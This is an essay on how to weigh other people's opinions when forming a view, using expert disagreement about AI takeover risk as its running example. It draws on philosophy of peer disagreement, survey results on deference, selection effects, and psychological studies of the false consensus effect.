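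According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Elga considers it completely uncontroversial that an extra opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of those you have already counted. Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013. Suppose Beth answers a question on a logic exam, and Chad copies her answer. If he first checked her work, or at least checked that she was good at logic, Lackey thinks his agreement is some evidence that her answer is right. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey thinks that is because someone who forms beliefs so irrationally isn't a peer. In her view, neither case requires a principle that dependent opinions don't count.

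Barnett replies that Lackey's treatment of blind copying works only if peers must be equally rational. If they must instead be equally likely to be right, as Elga holds, then Chad is Beth's peer, since his answers are exactly as accurate as hers.

Barnett also gives an example in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. Since the millions were bound to agree with each other, their verdict is no stronger evidence than hers, and an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Similarly, if a hundred engineers all judge future AI systems by extrapolating from the failures of present ones, their shared conclusion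 may be no stronger evidence than one engineer's, even if they have never met.

Barnett concludes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if you could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This allows for degrees of dependence. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. Hearing Beth's answer should make you 83% confident in it. If Chad reaches the same answer independently, your confidence should rise to 96%, but if he always copies her, it should stay at 83%. Suppose instead that Chad starts from Beth's answer, corrects half of her mistakes, and never changes a correct answer. Then his agreement should raise your confidence to about 91%.

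Lackey is right that a critical reader's agreement can add evidence, and as Barnett's account explains, this is because the reader might have disagreed. Barnett suggests asking how likely someone persuaded by an argument would have been to accept it if it had been a bad one. This question is useful for AI risk because many people on each side have taken their arguments from a few prominent writers. A colleague who rejected several steps of the case for AI takeover before accepting its conclusion adds more evidence than one who found every step convincing.

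### Whom people follow on AI

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke, who writes on AI risk, said he suspected that few of the people who gave timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people.

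Clarke then asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. He published the 91 responses, collected in October 2022, in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest.

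The results partly support Clarke's suspicion. Five people accounted for much of the deference, and they weren't all independent of one another, because some relied on similar assumptions and arguments. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together for this reason. Yet many respondents said they relied on their own judgement. Some may have overstated this, since forming one's own view carries prestige on these forums. It is also unclear how carefully a person must examine someone else's argument before the conclusion becomes their own, and Clarke acknowledges that respondents may have drawn the line in different places.

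The survey is dated, since it took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered timelines, not the probability of catastrophe, and anyone on the forums could take part. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences may follow different people from those the forum users follow, or follow nobody because they have hardly thought about the question.

Field's more recent survey didn't ask where people's opinions came from, so we can't tell what produced the clusters he found. Experts who agree on several linked questions may have learned from the same people, or each may have seen that one belief supports another. Shared teaching is probably part of the explanation for his safety researchers, since most of them came from one fellowship.

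Samir can reduce double counting by asking colleagues for their first-order views and the sources they relied on most. Suppose ten of them say 30%, and eight of those say they trust the same forecaster. He should count the forecaster once and give the eight only a little extra weight for having judged the forecaster trustworthy. If Samir's own 20% also relies partly on this forecaster, he should count that opinion less than he otherwise would.

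### Who becomes a safety researcher

A head count can mislead even if everyone formed their opinion independently, because people's opinions influence which jobs they take. Some people go into safety research because they fear a catastrophe, while people who think the fear is exaggerated more often build AI systems or work on something else.

Suppose that 1,000 students read the arguments for AI takeover, and 300 find them convincing. Half of the convinced students go into safety research, but only 1% of the others do. The safety field then has 157 members, 96% of whom are convinced, compared with only 18% of the 843 students who go elsewhere. Neither figure is close to the 30% of all students who find the arguments convincing.

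Suppose the arguments had been much weaker and convinced only 100 of the 1,000 students. By the same calculation, 59 students would become safety researchers, and 85% of them would be convinced. A third as many people are convinced, but agreement within the safety field has fallen only from 96% to 85%. So near-unanimity among safety researchers is poor evidence that the arguments are strong. The size of the field would be better evidence in this example, although in practice it also depends on funding and on how many people have heard the arguments.

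The same reasoning applies to engineers. If people who consider a technology dangerous tend not to build it, the people who build it will mostly think it safe, however dangerous it is. Resignations can strengthen the effect. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company's staff became slightly less worried on average, even though no one there had changed their mind.

A count within either group can accurately describe that group, but it isn't a good guide to what competent people conclude when they consider the evidence. Combining the two groups helps only if the sample contains them in the right proportions and also includes people who read the arguments and went into neither line of work.

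People's jobs may change their opinions too. Safety researchers spend their days with worried colleagues and examples of AI systems behaving badly, while engineers spend theirs fixing such behaviour. To find out how much of the groups' difference in opinion comes from their work, researchers would have to survey students before they specialise and again some years later.

In the meantime, Samir can give more weight to opinions that he couldn't have predicted from a person's job, since predictable opinions are weak evidence, according to Barnett. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 1% after ten years in the field should therefore move him more than one who puts it at 30%. Among engineers, the 30% estimate should move him more. But newspapers are more likely to interview an engineer who fears her own work than one who doesn't, so he should expect such dissenters to seem more common than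 they are.

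## Generalising from oneself to others

So far Samir has learned about his colleagues from what they tell him. He can also reason about them from his own case, which is called self-generalisation. He might think, "I trust my own judgement about AI, and my colleagues' minds work much like mine, so I should trust their judgement too." Or he might think, "I find the arguments for AI takeover worrying, so many of my colleagues probably do too."

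Samir generalises from himself to his colleagues in both cases. If the reasoning about trust is sound, his colleagues' opinions should affect his considered credence, whereas the reasoning about opinion only gives him a field estimate. He could have great faith in his colleagues' judgement without knowing what they think about AI, or he could know their views and have no faith in their judgement.

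### From trust in oneself to trust in others

Nobody can prove that their own mind is reliable without using it. If I check my memory against my diary, I have to trust my eyesight, and I have to remember that the diary is mine. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), starts from the question of how far people should trust themselves, and goes on to argue that self-trust commits them to trusting others. As Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, explains, Allan Gibbard had made a similar argument in 1990. It goes roughly like this:

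1. I rely on my own faculties without independent proof that they are reliable.
2. This is reasonable, since otherwise I would have to be a sceptic about everything.
3. Other people's faculties resemble mine.
4. So it would be inconsistent to trust mine by default and give theirs no trust at all.

Foley and Gibbard support the third step with facts about how people come to think as they do. From infancy we depend on what others tell us, so we get our most basic concepts and assumptions from them. People also grow up in similar surroundings, and their minds work in broadly the same way.

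Ruth, who puts the chance of AI takeover at 2%, trusts her sense of which arguments about AI are good. She got much of that sense from her supervisors and from papers that Samir has also read. On Foley's argument, she should therefore give Samir's judgement some trust before she has checked his record. This matters for AI risk because nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so no expert could be trusted on the question if trust required one.

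Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), puts more weight on how people use their faculties. She calls people conscientious when they use them as well as they can to reach the truth. I can't prove without circularity that being conscientious leads to the truth, but I trust myself when I am conscientious. If I look carefully at other people, I will find that some have the same qualities I trust in myself, and that a few have more of them. So I should trust them too, sometimes more than myself. When I disagree with one of them, the conflict is partly within my own self-trust, because I rely on myself both for my view and for my judgement that they are trustworthy. Zagzebski would settle it by asking which of the two would survive further conscientious reflection.

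Ruth thinks the best reason to trust her 2% estimate is that she habitually checks her own arguments for mistakes. She has seen Samir do the same, so on Zagzebski's view she has the same kind of reason to trust his 20% estimate.

### What happens when the other person disagrees

Foley's argument gives Ruth reason to trust Samir because his mind resembles hers, but his answer of 20% is a sign that their minds may differ. The argument is therefore weakest when they disagree, which is when Ruth needs it most. Foley accepts this. Mogensen reports that, on Foley's view, evidence of disagreement makes it harder to extend trust from oneself to others, so the argument supports a broadly steadfast response to dissent.

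However, this disagreement is only a weak sign that Ruth's and Samir's minds work differently. They disagree on one question, for which there is very little evidence, and agree about hundreds of technical matters, such as which experiments are sound and why a training run failed.

Mogensen describes another way to resist trusting a dissenter. Two people might agree about everything in ethics except one question, on which their intuitions clash. They would then have learned that being right about the rest of ethics may be no guide to who is right about this question, which could be a special case. AI risk may be such a question too, since researchers who agree about how neural networks learn still give estimates of the risk from near zero to near certainty. Ruth could conclude that Samir's skill with training runs is little evidence that he can judge the risk of a takeover well. But the same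 argument applies to her own skill in reinforcement learning, so it weakens her estimate as well as his.

Papulis (2014), in *From Self-Trust to Other-Trust*, argues that the charge of inconsistency applies only to people who trust themselves for a reason. If I trust myself because I reason carefully, I should also trust other people who reason carefully. But if I trust myself without any such reason, perhaps because I can't help it, consistency doesn't require me to trust others.

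This is a serious problem for an argument that starts from our lack of independent proof. But it doesn't help the many experts on AI risk who give reasons for trusting their own estimates, such as their training, the years they have spent on the subject, or the systems they have built. Anyone who cites such credentials for their own estimate has to give some credit to a dissenter with the same credentials.

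Other philosophers deny that we owe anyone trust before we have evidence about them. According to *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, we have to learn by observation which people to trust and in what circumstances. *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* describes a view on which one's own experience is the only basic source of evidence. On this view, the fact that something seems true to you doesn't by itself give me a reason to believe it, but I usually know enough about other people for their impressions to count as evidence. For example, I know that when someone seems to see a squirrel, there is nearly always a squirrel in front of them.

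Ruth can check Samir's judgement in this way when he predicts the result of an experiment, but not when he predicts a catastrophe. If he has to earn her trust on catastrophes specifically, he hasn't earned any. Yet the same view lets her rely on how the arguments seem to her, although her own record is no better, so she needs a reason to treat herself and Samir so differently.

### What only one's own perspective can do

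Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, argues that we are justified in placing a "fundamental trust" in our own moral perspective that we don't owe to people who disagree. His reason is that only my own current intuitions can guide my reasoning directly. If it strikes me that breaking a certain promise would be wrong, I can go straight on to ask what I should do instead. If I hear that it strikes you as harmless, I have only learned something about you, and I still have to decide what to make of it. Wedgwood accepts that disagreement can make it rational to become less confident in a moral belief, but denies that it always requires us to give the belief up.

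Similarly, when Ruth reads an argument that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, one step seems mistaken to her, and she can reason from that impression. She knows only through a report that the step seems sound to Samir. Wedgwood correctly describes this difference in how she has access to the two impressions, but it doesn't show that hers is more likely to be right.

His argument also covers only current intuitions. Suppose Ruth finds a note she wrote five years ago, after reading the same argument, in which she accepted the step and put the risk at 15%. Although that impression was her own, it can't guide her reasoning directly any more than Samir's can. If she says that she understands the subject better now, Machuca's (2024) point in *Disagreement* applies: when we claim to have improved on an earlier belief, we also admit that we can be wrong about such things, and we have to ask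 why it couldn't happen again.

Mogensen argues that another person's moral intuition gives me as much initial reason to believe something as the same intuition would if it were mine. To defend this, he adapts Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival isn't whether some future person will be me. Mogensen argues that, similarly, it doesn't matter for moral knowledge whose intuition it is. If two people's moral intuitions clash and neither has anything more to say, he thinks they should both suspend judgement.

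Neither philosopher wrote about forecasts, and Mogensen leaves open whether his conclusion extends beyond ethics. Most of Ruth's case for 2% is arguments that she and Samir can write down and examine together. Wedgwood's special trust could apply at most to what remains after that, such as her sense that a chain of six plausible steps is too long to believe, and Samir will have his own sense about that chain.

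David Enoch has a more general argument for giving one's own perspective a special role. In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), he denies that we can or should treat ourselves as "truthometers", devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth. I can't stand back from my own mind and read it like one of Christensen's two watches, because I would have to use my mind to interpret the reading. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, reconstructs the rest of Enoch's argument along these lines:

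1. I can't eliminate my own perspective when I assess how reliable a colleague is.
2. So a large part of my evidence about him is his track record as I see it.
3. If I think he has got something wrong, that counts as evidence that his judgement is worse than mine.
4. So when we disagree, I should trust him less than myself, unless I have a special reason not to, such as being drunk.

On this account, Ruth can judge Samir less reliable than herself because of the very disagreement in question. If he says 20% and the evidence, as she sees it, supports 2%, she can conclude that he has made a mistake. This breaks the independence principle, and anyone who reasoned this way often enough would reach the absurd conclusion in Elga's horse-race example. Lee also notes the odd consequence that Samir could fall below Ruth in her estimation but could never rise above her by agreeing with her. When he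 is right as she sees it, she gets evidence only that he is as reliable as she is.

Enoch accepts that this begs the question against the dissenter. According to Lee, he thinks that some question-begging of this kind is harmless and that without it we would have to be radical sceptics. He also replies to the complaint that Samir could mark Ruth down in the same way. Ruth marks Samir down because she thinks his answer is wrong, not because it differs from hers. That difference would count equally against both of them.

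Lee answers that Ruth can also see, from her own perspective, that Samir thinks she is wrong. She also knows that she makes mistakes, and she had good reason to think that he makes no more than she does. Enoch counts Samir's record as she sees it but leaves out these other facts, which are also part of her evidence. Lee concludes that Enoch's argument works only for people who don't recognise their own fallibility, and that hardly anyone is like this.

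Lee's answer seems right. I can only use my own mind to find out that I'm colour-blind, but once I have, I should stop trusting myself to sort red wires from green. Similarly, Ruth has to use her own judgement to decide how far to trust it, but she doesn't have to decide in her own favour.

Machuca adds that self-trust and self-knowledge can rarely settle a real dispute, because we know so little about how reliable either side is. He cites psychological evidence that people often overestimate their abilities and wrongly think they are less prone to bias than others. Ruth has to start from how the arguments seem to her, but she needs a further reason to rank her reading of them above Samir's.

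### One's own view as a sample of one

Now suppose Samir has just moved to a new department. He has seen no surveys and has never talked to his new colleagues about AI risk. Someone asks him what share of them put the risk at 10% or more. Samir himself puts the risk at 20%. Should his own estimate affect his guess?

Psychologists used to think that people shouldn't generalise from their own views to those of others, and they named the tendency the false consensus effect. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, questioned the standard assumption that relying on their own attitudes makes people worse at predicting those of others. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that some reliance on one's own views is statistically sound. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept this argument and explain it in detail, but they think people rely on their own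 views far too much.

Most people are in the majority. If 70% of a department hold some view, 70% of its members would be right to guess that most of the department agrees with them. Krueger and Clement give an example of four questions that each divide people 70 to 30. If people's answers to the questions are unrelated, 65% of them will side with the majority on at least three questions, and only 8% will do so on one or none. So someone who doesn't know which of their opinions are unusual does best to assume that each one is common.

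Dawes (1999) explains the same point in terms of correlation. The more common a view is, the more likely any one person is to hold it. Correlation works in both directions, so the fact that one person holds a view is evidence that the view is common. He sees no reason to make an exception when that person is oneself.

Two people can therefore make different estimates without either having reasoned badly. In another of Krueger and Clement's examples, a woman enjoys Ingmar Bergman's films and her fiancé doesn't. Her estimate of the films' popularity is higher than his. At least one of the estimates must be inaccurate, but each may be the right conclusion from what that person knows.

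### Two-thirds and one-third

We can calculate how far apart such estimates should be. Let p be the share of Samir's colleagues who put the risk at 10% or more. Samir knows nothing about them, so he starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. His best estimate of p is then one-half.

He then counts himself as one member of the group, chosen at random. If the share is p, the chance that such a person holds the view is also p. The fact that he holds it therefore makes high values of p more likely and low values less likely, in proportion to p. His new estimate is

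∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Ruth, who puts the risk at 2% and has the same prior, weights each value by 1 − p instead, and her estimate is 1/3.

Krueger and Clement do the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each of them red or blue. The number of blue chips could be anything from 0 to 100, and each of these 101 possibilities has a probability of 0.99%. If you draw a blue chip, the probability that 80 chips are blue rises to 1.58%, and the probability that only 20 are blue falls to 0.40%. Averaged over all 101 possibilities with their new probabilities, the expected share of blue chips is 67%.

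For a large group, the general rule is simple. If k of the n people you know about hold a view, you should expect the share in the whole group to be

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Your own view counts as one of the n observations. If Samir and Ruth tell each other their views, each knows of one person who holds the view and one who doesn't, so both should estimate 2/4, or 50%. Krueger and Clement point out that it makes no statistical difference which of the two observations is your own.

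Suppose somebody now surveys 300 colleagues at random, not including Samir or Ruth, and 108 of them put the risk at 10% or more. Samir adds himself and gets 110/303, or 36.3%. Ruth gets 109/303, or 36.0%. The table shows how their estimates come together as the survey grows, if they haven't told each other their views:

| Colleagues surveyed | Number at 10% or more | Samir's estimate | Ruth's estimate |
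|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 9 | 39.3% | 35.7% |
| 300 | 108 | 36.3% | 36.0% |

If N is the number of people surveyed, the gap between the two estimates is 1/(N + 3). The gap is 33 percentage points before the survey and a third of a point after 300 answers. It is therefore reasonable for experts to generalise from their own opinions when they know nothing about other people's, but doing so is of almost no use once someone has measured those opinions properly.

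AI Impacts received 1,489 answers to its extinction questions in 2024. If those answers were a random sample of the field, an expert's own view should change their estimate of what the field thinks by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An expert who took part in the survey should make no adjustment, because the results already include their answer.

The survey of 300 people settles almost nothing about AI itself. Samir and Ruth now agree about what their colleagues think, but he still puts the risk at 20% and she still puts it at 2%. Whether they should bring their estimates closer together depends on how much they trust each other's judgement and that of the people surveyed.

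Samir could also go wrong by combining the two kinds of self-generalisation. Before the survey, he might reason that two-thirds of his colleagues probably share his view, that they are good judges, and that his view is therefore probably right. Their agreement would be evidence if he had heard it from them. But he has only inferred it from his own opinion, so he would be counting that opinion twice.

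### What changes the result

The figure of two-thirds depends on dividing opinion into two camps. Suppose Samir instead divides estimates of AI risk into five bands: under 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, and 25% or more. If he starts by treating every way of distributing his colleagues among the bands as equally likely, he should expect a third of them to be in his own band and a sixth in each of the others. He should then expect half of his colleagues to be at 10% or more, rather than two-thirds. Ruth's estimate of that share is still one-third. So before Samir has any data on his colleagues, he should take his own view as a reason to raise his estimate of how many people agree with him, but he can't determine exactly how far from his view alone. After the survey of 300, the choice of bands hardly matters, because his estimate and Ruth's both come to about 36% whether they use two camps or five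 bands.

Experts also usually know something about their colleagues' views. Krueger and Clement use the uniform prior because it is the most cautious choice under complete uncertainty, but the method works with other priors too. Suppose an expert who puts the probability of AI takeover at 99% has gathered from papers and conversations that about one colleague in twenty agrees. If he trusts this impression as much as a random sample of twenty people, adding himself gives two in 21, or 9.5%. He should expect more agreement than someone who has the same impression and rejects the view, but much less than the two-thirds he would get from a uniform prior and his own view alone.

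If an expert also knows why his view is unusual, he should give it even less weight as evidence of what others believe. Someone who went into safety research because the arguments for AI takeover convinced him learns very little from his own conviction about what AI researchers in general believe. Treating his view as a random sample would be like drawing chips from an urn until you get a blue one and then reporting that your sample is blue.

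A biased survey can make an expert's own view useful again. Suppose that 300 of a field's 600 members answered a survey and the rest refused. Of those who answered, 108 put the risk at 10% or more. Samir, who also puts it at 10% or more, refused, and he thinks people's reasons for refusing may be connected with their opinions. In the extreme case, he can learn nothing about the other refusers from the answers, and the only refuser's view he knows is his own. He should then expect about two-thirds of the refusers to be at 10% or more, which gives 51% for the whole field. If Ruth, who puts the risk below 10%, had refused instead, she would have got 35%. Thomas Dietterich, who read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer, is in something like this position, although he has probably talked to other people who declined.

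The extreme case is unlikely, because people who refuse a survey usually have something in common with those who answer. The more they have in common, the closer both estimates will be to 36%. But an expert who thinks a survey is badly biased can't simply replace it with their own view. Samir's view is only one observation about the refusers, and he would learn much more from a small random sample of them.

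A large, unbiased survey can also cover the wrong people. If the 300 colleagues are authors at academic conferences, their answers may be weak evidence of what staff at AI companies think. Without other evidence, an engineer at one of those companies might learn more about her co-workers' views from her own opinion than from the survey. In practice, she can ask them, and if twenty co-workers chosen at random told her what they thought, her own opinion would again be only one of 21.

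Jacob Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone depends on the same conditions. His own fear is one observation about Anthropic's staff, and an unrepresentative one, because few of his colleagues were worried enough to resign. What his colleagues told him would be much better evidence, unless he heard mainly from those who agreed with him.

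## Egocentric bias in estimating what others think

Samir's own opinion is some evidence of what his new colleagues think, but egocentric bias would lead him to rely on it too much. Psychologists have looked for this bias mainly in students, and in their early experiments they couldn't distinguish it from sensible guessing.

### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, describe four studies at Stanford University. In the best known, they asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated what percentage of other students would agree. The 48 who agreed estimated 62% on average, and the 32 who refused estimated 33%.

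The other three studies used questionnaires. When 104 students only imagined the request, the gap was about the same (61% against 30%). Another 320 students read about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to let a supermarket use a film of them in an advertisement, and those who would choose an option again thought it more popular than the others did. In the last study, 80 students described themselves on 34 points, and the gap went in the expected direction on 32 of them. The gap was most striking for predictions about the world, which are the closest match to views on AI risk. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade thought that 63% of students expected the same, while those who didn't expect it thought that 35% did.

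In 1985, Mullen and colleagues reviewed 115 tests of the false consensus effect. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* later used two of the original dilemmas and found the effect among both Koreans and European Americans.

People can show this effect while knowing that they are in a minority, because it is measured by comparing their estimate of how many people agree with them with the estimate made by people who disagree. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would, but Ross and colleagues expect him to think it less unusual than other people do. Similarly, an expert who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe might guess that one colleague in ten agrees, while experts who reject that view might guess one in fifty.

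People also infer more about someone's personality from choices unlike their own. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than of someone who refused. An expert who thinks nearly everyone shares her view of AI risk may likewise look for traits such as timidity or greed to explain why the others disagree.

### What would show a bias

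Two people who know only their own opposite opinions should give estimates 33 points apart, so the 29-point gap in the sandwich-board experiment doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. The students did know something about each other, so the justified gap was probably smaller than 33 points, but the experiment can't show how much smaller.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, therefore use a stricter definition. People are biased if they give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly chosen person from the same population. So if two people know the same set of decisions, including each other's, neither person's estimate should lean towards their own decision.

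Krueger and Clement tested for overuse of one's own answers by correlating each person's answers with that person's errors in estimating other people's. This test doesn't require everyone to have the same information. In one of their examples, actors A and B are each popular with 70% of filmgoers, and C and D with only 30%. A woman likes A, B and C but not D. If she estimates that 80% of filmgoers like each of her three favourites and 20% like D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. She overestimates the popularity of the actors she likes and underestimates that of the one she doesn't, and the correlation between her tastes and her errors is 0.66. If she instead estimates 60% for her favourites and 40% for D, the correlation is −0.17. She relies on her own tastes both times but overuses them only with the more extreme estimates.

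In the experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". They then estimated what percentage of people would agree with each, and Krueger and Clement compared these estimates with figures from a national sample. The average correlation between a student's own answers and the errors in their estimates was 0.16. This is small, but it should be zero, because a person who can predict her errors from her own answers can avoid some of them.

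Krueger and Clement warned some of the students that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others do, showed some the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for others. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the bias. The correlation measuring the bias was 0.12 for students who got no help and 0.22 for those who got both, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback made the estimates more accurate, reducing the typical error from about 22 percentage points to 19.

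The students' estimates would have been even less accurate if they had ignored their own answers, since the estimates tracked the true percentages only to the extent that students relied on those answers. But students with unusual answers relied on them as much as students with typical answers did, so their estimates were the most biased. An expert with an extreme estimate of AI risk may have the same problem if he doesn't know that it is extreme.

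### Oneself against an anonymous other

In their second experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students about a single statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each student estimated how many people would agree, learned the answer of another participant, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated again. The final estimates differed by 21 points depending on the student's own answer, and by less than 10 depending on the other participant's.

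The clearest comparison is between students whose partner had given the opposite answer. Counting themselves, they all knew of one person who agreed with the statement and one who didn't, so their estimates of the percentage who agreed should have been the same on average. But those who agreed estimated 59%, and those who disagreed estimated 47%.

These students expected a partner's own answer to sway the partner's estimate. They guessed that a partner who agreed with the statement would estimate 66% and that one who disagreed would estimate 48%. But they didn't correct their own estimates for the same effect.

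In a third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to imagine they had met 20 of its participants by chance, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. Students who would have agreed themselves then estimated that 67% of the study's participants had agreed, while students who would have refused estimated 52%. The 15-point gap between the two groups should have been less than 5 points.

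Both estimates were also far too low, since 20 agreements out of 20 suggest a figure above 90%. People underuse samples even when their own opinions are irrelevant. When Krueger and Clement asked another 97 students about an urn of red and blue chips, three-quarters still estimated 50% blue after imagining that they had drawn one blue chip. So the earlier students may have neglected other people's choices partly because they neglect small samples in general. They were also judging imaginary encounters, with no reward for accuracy.

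### When the evidence is in plain sight

In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) used real choices and paid people for accurately estimating what others chose. Sixteen participants at a time made a series of choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants before estimating those of the other eleven. They still used their own choice as a guide, but gave it less weight than the choices they had been shown.

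In their later study, Engelmann and Strobel made the information slightly harder to get. They put participants in groups of four and gave each person 10 euros. Anyone could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from each group member and paid 10 euros to one of them at random. Participants then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had called for a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right.

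Some participants learned how many people in their own group had called for a lottery. Others saw only how much money they now had, but could work out the number from that. For example, someone who had called for a lottery and ended up with 16 euros must have won one of two lotteries, so exactly one other member had called for one.

This small obstacle was enough to bring the effect back. Among participants who saw only their own winnings, ten groups had members who made different choices. In all ten, those who had called for a lottery gave higher estimates than those who hadn't, by an average of nearly four people out of twelve. Among participants who had the number in front of them, those who had called for a lottery gave the lower estimates in seven of nine such groups.

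The reversal makes sense if people looked mainly at the other three members of their group. If three of the four called for a lottery, each of those three saw two others who had, while the fourth saw three.

Few participants seem to have tried the calculation and got it wrong. Those who saw only their winnings spent less time on their estimates (59 seconds) than those who saw the number (77 seconds), and ten of the eleven who mentioned using their group's number had worked it out correctly. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the underlying problem is a failure to use information that isn't prominent, and that this failure has little to do with egocentricity.

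Krueger and Clement's second experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because students could see the other person's answer and still gave it less than half the weight of their own. The two pairs' studies differed in too many ways to say exactly why their results conflict. Money alone can't explain the difference, since Engelmann and Strobel offered everyone the same 15 euros in their later study and the effect returned. To avoid the bias, people may need both a reason to be accurate and information they can't overlook.

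An expert who could look up a survey of AI researchers is much like the participants who saw only their winnings. The figures are public and take a few minutes to find, but someone answering a journalist or speaking on a panel may not think to look. If Engelmann and Strobel are right, the expert will rely on their own opinion but would readily set it aside if shown the figures. Anyone who wants good estimates of the field's views should therefore show people the survey results when asking them, since a warning about bias did not help Krueger and Clement's students.

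Prominent statistics can also mislead people. Participants who saw their group's number were no more accurate than those who saw only their winnings (6 of 48 were exactly right, compared with 10 of 48), apparently because they gave too much weight to a sample of four. An expert who has just read a newspaper's poll of 50 researchers could give it too much weight in the same way.

### Why people overrate their own view

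Ross and colleagues suggested that people mostly know others like themselves. Suppose Samir holds a view shared by 30% of his field but 80% of his team. If he estimates the field's opinion from the people he works with, his estimate will be much too high, even if he gives his own opinion no extra weight. A survey would show the same gap in estimates between people who share his view and people who don't, whether they overrate their own opinions or mostly know people who agree with them.

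Krueger and Clement doubt that such selective exposure is the main cause, because feedback about the true percentages should then have reduced the bias. But learning how many people like poetry doesn't help someone estimate how many wake easily at night, so students could still have been thinking of their friends when they judged each new statement.

One's own view is also more salient than other people's, coming to mind first and in the most detail. Krueger and Clement suspect that people react to a question before they hear anyone else's answer. Salience would explain why Engelmann and Strobel's participants ignored information they had to work out. But it can't explain everything, because the students who learned a partner's answer paid enough attention to it to predict the partner's estimate.

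People may also understand the question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found a larger false consensus effect for general questions than for specific ones, and that people who made different choices tended to interpret the options differently. If Samir takes "AI catastrophe" to include a million deaths while Ruth takes it to mean extinction, he will give a higher probability than she does. He will also expect higher answers from colleagues, because he assumes they understand the question as he does. A precise definition would reduce both differences.

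Finally, people may want others to agree with them because agreement makes their own choices look reasonable. Krueger and Clement tested a version of this idea, in which people like to think well of themselves and others, and so might claim desirable traits and attribute them to everyone else. But the bias was just as strong after they adjusted for how desirable each statement was. This doesn't tell us much about AI experts, who have more at stake than students asked whether they like poetry. An engineer may find her work easier to justify if she believes most of her colleagues think it is safe, and a campaigner is more persuasive if he can say that the field agrees with him. A clearer definition would help if experts had misunderstood the question, but it might not remove a motive of this kind.

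### Two ways to measure the mistake

A group can misjudge its own opinions without any egocentric bias, so we need two measures. Suppose 30% of a field hold some view about AI. On average, those who hold it estimate that 55% of the field do, and those who reject it estimate 35%. The egocentric gap is the difference between these two estimates, or 20 points. The average error is the whole field's average estimate minus the true share. Here the average estimate is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 35% = 41%, so the average error is +11 points.

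Either measure can be zero when the other is large:

| Situation | True share | Estimate by holders | Estimate by others | Egocentric gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses high, holders more so | 30% | 55% | 35% | 20 points | +11 points |
| Errors cancel out | 30% | 44% | 24% | 20 points | 0 |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 60% | 25% | 25% | 0 | −35 points |

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. It can arise when people hide their opinions and take other people's silence at face value. Suppose 60% of a department privately worry about AI takeover, but nobody mentions it at seminars for fear of seeming unserious. Worried and unworried researchers observe the same silence, and both groups conclude that only about a quarter of their colleagues are worried.

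Ross and colleagues say explicitly that the false consensus effect can occur even when everyone's estimates are too low. For example, parents who abuse their children and parents who don't might all underestimate how common abuse is, and the abusive parents could still give the higher estimate.

The sandwich board figures show that a larger gap between two groups' estimates can accompany a smaller average error. When the board read "Eat at Joe's", 70% of students agreed to wear it. Those who agreed estimated that 61% would, and those who refused estimated 43%, so the gap was 17.5 points and the average error was about −14 points. When it read "Repent", 50% agreed, and the estimates were 63.5% and 23%. The gap more than doubled to about 40 points, but the average error was only about −7 points. Even the students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" underestimated how many others would, although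 the phrase "false consensus" suggests overestimation.

The two mistakes call for different advice. In the silent department, telling worried researchers to rely less on their own opinions would worsen their mistake, because they are the majority and their worry is one of the few reliable signs of what the others think. They need an anonymous survey instead.

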